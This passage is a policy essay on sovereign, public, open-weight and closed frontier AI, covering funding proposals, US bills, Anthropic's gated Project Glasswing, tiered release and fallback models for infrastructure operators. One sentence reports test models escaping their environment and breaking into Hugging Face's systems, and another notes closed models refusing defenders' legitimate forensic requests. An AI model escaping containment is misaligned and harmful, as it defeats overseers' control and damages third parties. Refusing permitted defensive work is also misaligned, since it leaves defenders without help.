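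Tan and colleagues want public money to support models throughout their life, including the later stages of training, deployment, inference and the collection of user data to improve the next version. Public institutions such as national laboratories and universities would host and maintain the models, and private developers would make commitments on openness and safety. This proposal follows from their view of models as impure public goods. A small electricity company could benefit more from help running a model than from a better model it can't run. Unlike a training grant, which ends when the training does, the proposal would also commit the state to spending that grows with use.

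*Airbus for AI* makes the corresponding proposal for states that host no leading developer. It follows the example of Airbus, which France, Germany and later Britain and Spain built up because their separate aircraft manufacturers were too small to compete with American ones. Canada, Japan, Germany, South Korea and other middle powers would combine their national AI efforts in one Public AI Company. Each country would contribute an existing national champion, a national laboratory or a new partnership. They would share the first and most expensive stage of training, and each national body would then adapt the model to its own language and run it in local data centres.

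The proposed company would start cautiously, with about four laboratories rather than twenty, to avoid paralysis, and would first build demand for existing open models. According to the paper, spending $30 million on a public model or $500 million on a data centre is not enough to match the leading American and Chinese developers, and a $2 billion frontier model should not be the company's first product. States could help by taking equity in the company, promising to buy its services, and giving it access to public data and computing.

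The comparison with Airbus fails because published weights are a public good, available even to those who haven't paid for them. Airbus can withhold an aircraft until an airline pays, but a consortium that publishes its weights can't make users pay, and countries outside it can have the model for free. The paper acknowledges this problem, calling open source "a mode of production, not a business model", and predicts that the company will earn money by serving models at scale. But the company would compete with every other host of its weights. To make a profit, it would need better service, some unpublished models or customers who had committed in advance to buy from it.

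The 12 recommendations in the US House committees' report include an American open-weight AI initiative, under the heading "Build the American Alternative". The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees asked whether current strategy forces American organisations to choose between expensive proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The two chairmen also urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

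The committees devote only about one of the report's 50 pages to the alternative, and about eight to identifying which models are in use, sharing threat information and strengthening defences. Those measures would help a power company learn that it depends on a Chinese model, but the initiative would have to supply the replacement, which requires money for training as well as a plan.

The bill advancing in Congress is even more modest. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), published on 6 September, describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The description matches the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, listed as H.R. 10152 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026). Its sponsor is Gabe Evans, a Republican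 from Colorado.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from adopting American open models, work with companies and startups, and develop policies to support adoption. As Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) describes it, the department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks to data, supply chains and national security. It would then publish a comparison of their cost, performance and adoption with those of American open models, which a utility could find useful. But Evans's announcement mentions no money for training or running models, so the bill would promote open models that companies have already paid for.

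"Congress advances" also overstates the bill's progress. Evans introduced it on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, sending it to the full committee. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, still lists it at the committee stage. Bills that were further along had stalled too. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

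In September the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) endorsed a statement by the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and nonprofits led by Carnegie Mellon. The statement calls for more investment, without specifying an amount, and for cooperation between industry, universities and government.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would require very little public money. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The institute would have Congress require any laboratory that used this protection to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

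This is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses the complaint about irregular releases, and it would draw on the companies with the best models. Its effect would depend largely on how lawmakers define "capable". Under a loose definition, a laboratory could keep to the schedule by releasing models too weak to threaten its own sales, and nobody would choose those over Kimi. If the standard were demanding, a laboratory might decide to do without the protection. The risk evaluation could also delay a release that customers were counting on. A defence ministry would have more models to choose from, but no say over their languages, their size or whether they met military needs.

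### Grants, computing, purchases and legal incentives

The proposals use four main instruments, which differ most in who bears the loss if the model turns out badly.

| Instrument | What the state gives | Who bears the loss if the model is poor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money before the work is done | Taxpayers | The developer gets paid whether or not anyone uses the model |
| Public computing time | Use of public machines | Taxpayers | Engineers, data and later running costs need other funding |
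| Purchase commitment | A promise to pay for a model or service that meets set requirements | Mostly the developer | The developer has to raise the cost of training first |
| Legal incentive | Relief from a legal restriction | Customers, if competition weakens in return for little | Companies that do not want the relief have no reason to take part |

Grants suit universities and nonprofits that have no product to sell and no investors. The funder can make full openness, including release of the training data, a condition of payment. Grants work less well for producing models that a power company would choose to use, because researchers may care more about publishing papers than about supporting customers.

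Public funding can take the form of computing time, which American politicians seem to find the easiest kind to support. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a two-year pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation, and offers researchers computing power, data, software and training. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, and approved a version of it again in June 2026. Shared computing helps researchers study and adapt open models, but a single project training a large one would occupy many of the machines for a long time while other researchers waited.

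Purchase commitments fit defence and infrastructure better. A group of ministries could promise to pay for a model that reads maintenance manuals in their languages, runs on an air-gapped network and passes their tests. Several developers could compete, and the state would owe nothing to those that failed. Although the model would be free to download, the state could pay a fixed sum on publication, like a prize, or buy installation, repairs and updates over several years. The second arrangement would make the supply more dependable, because the developer would have to stay in business and keep the model working to be paid.

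A legal incentive can attract companies that would ignore any grant a government could afford. But offering relief to every laboratory that publishes, as Congress can, doesn't ensure that a waterworks gets the specific model it needs or that anyone will maintain it. A state could use the legal incentive to get strong general models published and purchase commitments to get someone to adapt and support them.

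### The critics

The most common objection is that governments are bad at this kind of work. In a 2024 critique of public AI, Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers at an American national laboratory and at Microsoft, doubted whether government could build and run AI infrastructure as quickly as industry. Pace matters more here than in most public projects, because a model released two years late has probably lost its users to a free alternative.

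Tan and colleagues accept that public projects can be slow and that special interests can capture them. They reply that governments also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, and that public money can go to existing nonprofits. The examples show that states can build difficult things, but in each case the state did not have to keep up with private rivals releasing a better version every few months. The reply about nonprofits is more persuasive, because it means the state can fund the work without doing it.

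The same paper responds to critics who would regulate companies instead of funding alternatives. It argues that rules can curb harmful conduct but can't guarantee anyone access to a usable model. This argument is right, though limited. A regulator that forbids a power company from using a risky model can't ensure that a safer one is available at the same price.

Global Times accuses Washington of promoting American open models while putting warning labels on foreign ones. It presents China's policy as free of such motives, which is hard to believe coming from a state newspaper. It argues more convincingly that developers choose models for their cost and quality, so official encouragement will not make them switch to an American model that is worse or more expensive.

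Some of the history that the companies cite also counts against the need for public money. In the open letter of July 2026, Microsoft and the other signatories credit open-source pioneers of the 1980s with creating a shared foundation of knowledge for later engineers and entrepreneurs. Many of those pioneers were volunteers, and companies later paid for much of the work because they depended on it. The comparison is weaker for AI, because volunteers can write code on their own computers but cannot train a frontier model on them.

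In 2023 British officials considered and rejected calls for a state-backed AI model, "BritGPT". The government put money into public computing for researchers and set up a foundation-model taskforce that grew into what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave Britain experts who can test other people's models, but not a model of its own.

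## The case for relying on closed frontier models

Britain decided in 2023 to test other developers' models instead of paying for its own. Supporters of closed models think most governments should do the same, leaving the most capable models with the companies that train them and getting access by contract. Anthropic comes closest to holding this view in full, and OpenAI shares much of it. Both companies are concerned with the few models at the frontier and do not want every model closed.

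### Better models, with the cost shared

The simplest argument is that the best models are closed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's models still led most independent benchmarks, and that companies kept paying premium prices for them. A modest lead can matter a great deal in cyber defence, though it makes little difference to a ministry that wants its reports summarised.

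Firefox is the best-known example. Mozilla tested the browser's code with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model, according to Anthropic's May update on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Both models are closed, so the comparison doesn't show what a good open-weight model would have found. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

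The second attraction is cost. A closed developer pays to train, run and repair the model, and recovers the money from all its customers. A government that rents the model shares these costs with banks and software companies, and gets the next version without having to fund another training run itself. After an initial free period, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. A utility that submitted 100 million tokens of code and got 10 million back would have paid $3,750, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

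Renting looks worse for heavy routine use. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that beyond some volume owning the hardware is cheaper than paying by the token, and suggests that this volume is probably lower than people assume. A ministry that translates millions of intercepted messages has probably passed it.

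Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that investors have no reason to put billions into the next training run if a free model soon matches every leading one. He therefore calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" (quoted in cloudmagazin, 2026). Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that if the claims about distillation are true, open developers depend largely on spending by closed ones.

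Investors don't seem to have been discouraged so far. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when capable Chinese models had been available to download for over a year. People who think frontier AI is already advancing too fast would see Ball's prediction as an argument for open weights.

### Control after release

The developer of a closed model can see how customers use it, refuse a request, close an account, and repair a safeguard for everyone at once. The developer can do none of this for a copy running on someone else's machine. In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 as a service instead of publishing the weights. Nobody could predict how people would use the model, so it seemed safer to OpenAI to start with access it could adjust and widen over time. Keeping a model closed also leaves its developer free to publish the weights later.

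A defence ministry benefits indirectly from the developer's controls on access, because they keep criminals and hostile states from getting the same model. The ministry is not planning to abuse the model itself, and may well resent a supplier that monitors its work. The benefit lasts only while the developer protects the weights from theft and nobody else publishes a model as good.

Mishcon de Reya thinks closed weights only delay attackers. They keep out the less capable ones, but a government can train its own model or steal one. The firm would rather have engineers assume that the attacker has the best tools and build systems that survive anyway, as designers of encryption assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. Anthropic partly agrees. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but Anthropic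 argues that defenders can use those months.

Monitoring customers also does not protect against the developer's own mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took around ten days to notice, according to Mishcon de Reya.

The argument for keeping weights closed is strongest in biology. NVIDIA and the other signatories of the July 2026 industry letter maintained that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that equal access would have equal effects. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to every user within days. But a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best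 case. Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. If both sides get the same model under those conditions, the attacker gains more.

Amodei raises this as a concern that testing should settle. Whether any current model gives that much help is a separate question. The argument also applies only to publishing a model, not to a private copy that a government guards properly.

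### Project Glasswing and gated access

Gated access means that a developer gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Anthropic's main example is Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Participants used the gated model, Mythos Preview, to search their own code for flaws, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

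Restricting access to the model gave defenders a head start, whereas publishing the weights would have given attackers the same tool on the same day. Early results show that the defenders found many flaws but were slow to act on them. In seven weeks the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had fixed 75.

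That is 14 percent, though most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for making a repair, and some repairs may have gone uncounted. But several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier complained that Anthropic expected outsiders to trust its figures without the details. Anthropic answers that publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. This is true, but withholding them leaves everyone else unable to check the figures. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

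A head start is useful only to the extent that people repair flaws during it, and finding flaws was no longer the slow part of the work.

Restricting access also lets the developer decide who can use the model. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing in June, from more than 15 countries, including operators of power and water systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access. OpenAI similarly offers a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 to security researchers it approves. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need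 the most advanced tools, but it has admitted only about 200 organisations so far.

The AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create a "digital feudalism".

Anthropic has since widened access. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public with safeguards that pass some risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that replaced the company's single scheme for security professionals in October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to a break-in, and Anthropic aims to answer applicants within two days. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation carry out authorised mock attacks. Specialized Access lets up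 to 25 people test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

The rules for that last tier are awkward for a state that hosts no leading developer. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government, so a Japanese or French team that wanted the least restricted tools to test its own national grid would need permission from an American company and, in effect, from Washington. Anthropic generally requires applicants to let it retain their data, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that security teams were frustrated in June, when Anthropic disabled its newest models for everyone after a White House order.

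Small operators have a different problem, a lack of staff to use the model. A closed supplier can provide people as well as a model, which a download can't. Under a programme announced in October, Anthropic supplies models, engineers and threat research to security and engineering firms that already protect utilities, such as Dragos and Rockwell Automation. A small waterworks would benefit through a contractor without having to run anything itself. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that Anthropic did not say who would pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how the firms will test repairs without interrupting the water or the power.

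### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

In July, reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models prompted the industry letter. Critics accused Anthropic, which had not signed the letter, of wanting such a ban. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

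Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This could happen whether or not the models have open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. Amodei also fears that people will misuse models for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and that models' own aims will go wrong. Amodei thinks open weights may raise these risks, and wants testing to settle whether they do. But Amodei thinks that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce the risks, because law-abiding American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

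Amodei asks for three things instead:

- The United States should not sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop the smuggling of chips.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

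The proposals that Amodei welcomes would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to work, so even China would have to take part. Amodei thinks this might be possible for biological weapons because China also has reason to fear them.

None of the three measures forbids anyone to publish or download weights, but together they could still shrink the supply of good open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. Without American chips and distillation, the next Kimi would probably be weaker. Masnick (2026) makes this complaint in the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, which goes on to say that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The United States may find this outcome acceptable, but a country that relies on Chinese weights because it has no developer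 of its own would lose much of its alternative to renting American models.

Holding open and closed models to the same test would also restrict open models more. A closed model can pass because the service around it blocks dangerous requests, but an open-weight model has no such service, and anyone can train away its refusals. A fair test would therefore have to measure what the open-weight model can do without refusals, and some would fail where a closed model of equal ability passed. That may be the correct result, since the risks differ, but it would limit open release above some level of ability. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same differences, arguing that putting both kinds through one checkpoint would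 produce paperwork without equal protection.

Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team can. It supports an exemption below a threshold, but doesn't want AI laboratories to set the threshold alone. The details of the rules can greatly affect the cost. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue, while OpenAI backed a version without those provisions. Small developers already distrust the process in Washington. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that an unpublished federal testing framework could give some companies a head start.

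### What the companies told officials

Before the industry letter appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic made the familiar argument that developers lose control of a model after releasing it. OpenAI warned about distillation and said it supported open models within a "national framework", which it did not explain. A spokesperson added that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness".

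OpenAI's position then appeared to shift. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) took this as opposition to a ban, though Brockman did not say he opposed one. OpenAI signed the industry letter that weekend. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described its chief executive, Sam Altman, as trying to be on both sides.

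The change was smaller than it looked. The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions", but it also concedes that open weights carry real risks and accepts targeted legal action against unlawful copying of closed models. A company could sign it and keep warning officials about distillation. Ball's view that open weights deter investment is harder to reconcile with the letter.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, sees the warnings as regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules written that keep competitors out. *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, an article in The Next Web, quotes his post about Anthropic: "They won’t stop until they kneecap open source". The article also points out that Anthropic has a direct commercial grievance, since, by the White House's account, Moonshot distilled Fable to help build Kimi K3.

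Amodei's three measures serve Anthropic's commercial interest to different degrees. Action against distillation would protect its product directly, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese rivals. But the ban that Amodei rejected would also have protected its product, perhaps more. Lobbying figures add little evidence. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1.2 million, against $1.25 million for Nvidia and $5.99 million for Meta, which both publish weights (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). The two closed developers listed cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement as their lobbying subjects, so it is unclear how much they spent on open weights. Companies on both sides have money at stake, and the argument about biology is no weaker for coming from a company that profits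 from it.

The suspicion has lasted, however. Anthropic's draft AI bill leaked in October, and *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive again.

### A supplier's terms as a check on the state

A government that rents a model accepts the supplier's terms of use. Some people think this is a safeguard, because the state itself may misuse the model, while advocates of open weights treat it as a weakness.

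Before its break with the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the military not use its technology for surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 Google employees and others at OpenAI signed a letter asking their companies to insist on the same limits. The signatories accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies, each of which feared that another would give in.

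The case for letting suppliers limit how their models are used rests on secrecy and speed. Surveillance that once took thousands of analysts may soon take a few people and a model, but the law was written for surveillance that needed a large staff. If the work is classified, voters and most legislators won't hear of it. The supplier may be one of the few outsiders that knows enough to object, and it can refuse in advance, whereas a court usually acts afterwards. A supplier that publishes its model's weights loses the ability to refuse. In an interview with Ball, Interconnects raised the worry that the department could take an open model and use it for any purpose.

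Critics reply that elected governments should set these limits, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. A company that can veto a use it finds abhorrent can also veto one that parliament has approved. Grogan makes the same point by comparing the AI company to an electricity company that disapproves of an arms factory. The objection is stronger when the company is foreign. If Poland's parliament decided that the country needed autonomous drones on its border, a company in San Francisco could overrule it, even though the company is not accountable to Polish voters.

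The reply seems right in principle, but it assumes that legislators have set limits. Where they haven't, a supplier's terms may be the only written rule that goes beyond existing law. Those terms are a weak safeguard, though, because a ministry can switch to a rival with looser terms or download a model that comes with none, and on an air-gapped network the supplier may never learn of a breach.

Usage terms work better once the government has agreed to them. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* relayed reports in May that Washington was negotiating a new contract for classified use of Anthropic's models, including by the National Security Agency. The contract would reportedly omit the "all lawful use" clause the Pentagon had demanded and bar use of the model on Americans' data. A legislature could write the same prohibition into law, which would bind the agency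 whichever model it used, including a downloaded open-weight model.

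## The case for using both, with limits on what is released

A government can rent a closed model for work that needs the best one available, and keep an open-weight model as a backup in case it loses access. Many supporters of this approach also want limits on which weights developers publish, since an open-weight model good enough to replace a closed one may also be good enough to help an attacker. The two proposals conflict, because stricter limits on publication leave governments with a weaker backup.

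### Two suppliers and a stored copy

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, offer the most detailed advice to dependent states, those that have to get their frontier models from the United States or China. Both work at the University of Surrey, Woodward on cyber security and Rogoyski on AI. They wrote in August, two months after an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models worldwide. They want governments to enter the risk of another withdrawal in national risk registers and in the continuity plans of infrastructure operators, and to encourage a portfolio:

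- at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, with notice periods in the contracts where the suppliers will agree to them;
- one open-weight model, with the weights in local storage and enough hardware at home to run it;
- regular tests in which security-critical work switches from the rented model to the stored one;
- guarantees of continued access, which governments negotiate with each other.

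The stored copy matters most. A second American supplier helps if the first one fails or if Washington targets a single company, as it did in June, but not if Washington gives both the same order. China is the only other producer state, so a ministry that took the advice about different producer states literally would rent a Chinese closed model and send its data to a Chinese company. Most American allies would probably refuse to do that, but they could download Chinese weights and have a second source without sending their data anywhere.

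Renting an open-weight model from a cloud company is a poor substitute for storing a copy. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. A European utility that uses Kimi K3 on an American cloud as a backup could therefore lose access to both its main model and its backup through the same government's decisions. A utility that stores K3 also needs the hardware to run it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips.

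Woodward and Rogoyski want the guarantees to include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Their examples of bargaining power are the Dutch company ASML, which leads the world in machines for printing advanced chips, and Taiwan's chip manufacturer TSMC, but few dependent states have anything comparable to trade.

Their own account of satellite navigation suggests that guarantees have limited value. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because such assurances "are never fully credible". If that is right, a guarantee may make withdrawal less likely, but the state still needs the copy.

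### What NSPM-11 requires

Woodward and Rogoyski are about half right when they add that the United States has adopted the same posture for itself. They cite the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June.

Trump orders military and intelligence agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies" from diverse suppliers. The agencies must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They have 120 days to update their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. If a company repeatedly violates these policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, with waivers of up to a year.

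The text does not require an agency to store an open-weight model or practise switching to one. Its wording is "commercial or open-source", so an agency with three closed suppliers and suitable contract clauses would comply. The closest provision is an order to set up shared "data and model exchanges" across agencies' networks, which could hold a spare open-weight model. The clause on disabling systems seems to have had a narrower origin. According to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links it to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

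The United States can also rely on contracts in a way other states can't, because its suppliers are under its jurisdiction. If a Danish ministry signed the same clause with the same company, the US government could override it. The export order to Anthropic came one week after Trump signed the memorandum. Dependent states therefore have good reason to follow the stricter advice and hold the weights themselves.

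### A grid operator loses its model overnight

Suppose a national grid operator rents a closed model for its security team, programmers and maintenance planners, and also keeps Kimi K3 on a cluster in its own data centre. The closed model's developer is then ordered by its government to cut off foreign customers, and the operator loses access to that model.

The power stays on, because a sensible operator would never have let a language model balance supply and demand or trip a circuit breaker, and the small models that detect anomalies run on site. Only the office and security work changes.

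| Task | What happens on the fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting security logs and alerts | Continues | The work is routine, and K3 can do it |
| Writing detection rules and deciding which patches to install first | Continues | Staff already check the results |
| Reviewing ordinary code changes | Continues, with more human checking | K3 may miss flaws that the closed model would have caught |
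| Summarising maintenance reports | Continues, but slows at busy times | The cluster can serve only so many people at once |
| Hunting for unknown flaws in control software | Mostly stops | The best closed models are much better at it |
| Mock attacks on the operator's own network | Mostly stop | They require long chains of difficult steps |
| Jobs the closed model did unattended | Stop until staff have tested K3 on them | K3 may act differently on the same instructions |

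Woodward and Rogoyski name log sorting, detection rules, patch priorities and code review as defensive work that does not need a frontier model. How much of the other work can continue without the closed model depends on preparation. Moonshot warns that its K3 model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. If the closed model had permission to change firewall settings, the operator should not simply give K3 the same permission during an unplanned switch.

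If the order covers only one company, the operator can move the search for flaws to its second supplier, provided it has already signed the contract and completed the security checks. If the order covers every American supplier, the search stops. Losing access for three weeks, roughly how long foreign users went without Anthropic's more widely used model in June, would probably do little harm unless an attack came in that time. Losing it for a year would be much worse, because the attackers' models would keep improving. Woodward and Rogoyski say a trailing model provides a minimum level of capability but does not match the leading models.

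An open-weight fallback is also useful when an operator still has access to closed models. Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026) explains that Hugging Face had to fall back on GLM-5.2 in July because the closed models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender's forensic requests from an attacker's. A grid's security team could meet the same refusal during an intrusion.

### Release in tiers

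The operator's fallback can only be as good as the best weights the operator can get. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants developers to stop publishing the weights of some of the most capable models. *Beyond the Binary*, by its researchers Özcan and colleagues, proposes tiered release, with more openness for models that testing has shown to be safer.

Evaluators would test each model against specific threats, such as help with making a pathogen or attacking infrastructure. Developers could keep publishing the weights of models below the danger threshold, which Özcan and colleagues expect to be most of them. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed-off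 environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing left open what should happen to a model that fails. Under tiered release, the developer could still share it with fewer people.

OpenAI has run one such assessment. Before releasing GPT-OSS in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and measured how well it did. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available, and published it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI used its own standard without outside oversight, and that a standard based on existing models changes as new ones appear. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models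 of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

The middle tier could do more for infrastructure than its designers suggest. If developers gave the weights to grid operators and national cyber agencies as well as researchers, those users would have a stronger fallback than any public model, and criminals would not automatically get it too. An operator would need permission only once, but it would then keep the weights for years, and one leak would in effect make them public. The developer's government might also insist on choosing who qualifies, much as the US government already helps review applications for Anthropic's least restricted tools.

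### Limits on use instead of publication

American startups want lighter limits. On 22 July 2026 the Little Tech Association, a newly formed lobby group, wrote to the White House science chief, Michael Kratsios, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It asked for continued access to open models from any country and for better American ones. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* (2026) quotes the group's director, Harry Godfrey, calling for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer".

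The letter's signatories would base safeguards on a model's capability, its users and how they deploy it, rather than on whether its weights are public. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the signatories argue that most people will use the largest models through a hosting company even when the weights are public, because few can run models that large. The host can verify its customers, keep logs and limit how fast they use the model.

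The signatories accept stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure for models that a company in an adversary state controls or operates remotely. They would not apply those rules to public weights run on domestic machines unless the foreign company kept some control, had remote access or could see the data. The grid operator could therefore run K3 in its own data centre under ordinary rules, but a subscription to Moonshot's service would fall under the stricter ones.

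This distinction is sensible, but controls at the host stop only attackers who need a host. A foreign intelligence service with its own chips doesn't need one, and neither does a criminal whose model fits on a laptop. The signatories also have a lot to lose from anything stricter. In a survey cited in the letter, nearly half of the startups that responded ran most of their live workloads on open-weight models. One founder told reporters that a ban on Chinese models would make hundreds of companies "instantly die".

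### The cost of a spare, and whether it will work

An operator that follows the portfolio pays two suppliers, buys backup hardware it may never use and trains staff to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that price changes, new models and withdrawals have already pushed many organisations into using several suppliers. That is true, but using several models does not by itself provide a fallback. Fortune (2026) reported that the delivery company DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models, which are far cheaper. If the American provider became unavailable, DoorDash could not move the sensitive work to the open models unless it had already prepared them for it.

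A country could reduce the cost by sharing one cluster among its power, water and banking companies. Sharing backup equipment works well when failures are independent, as with a pool of emergency generators. But a withdrawal like the one in June affects every customer at once, so all the companies would need the cluster on the same night. The government would have to buy enough capacity for all of them or decide in advance whose work would wait.

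The fallback can also become less useful over time, even though its weights do not change, because staff forget how to run the model, software updates break its connections to other systems, and attackers acquire better models. Regular tests should catch the first two problems. Running some routine work on the fallback every day would probably catch them sooner, and would put the hardware to use. Keeping up with attackers requires newer weights.

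For a poor country, the money might do more good elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a pound spent on basic measures, such as patching software and managing passwords, almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model. They don't compare basic measures with a fallback cluster, and a small state should do so before buying one.

### Who sets the threshold, and who obeys it

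Tiers need a threshold, but none has been agreed. Özcan and colleagues would have government safety institutes such as Britain's AISI develop one, because formal international standards take too long. The institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and possibly with intelligence agencies that hold classified evidence on threats. But the institutes have different priorities. Britain's studies the dangers of frontier models, while Singapore's concentrates on particular applications.

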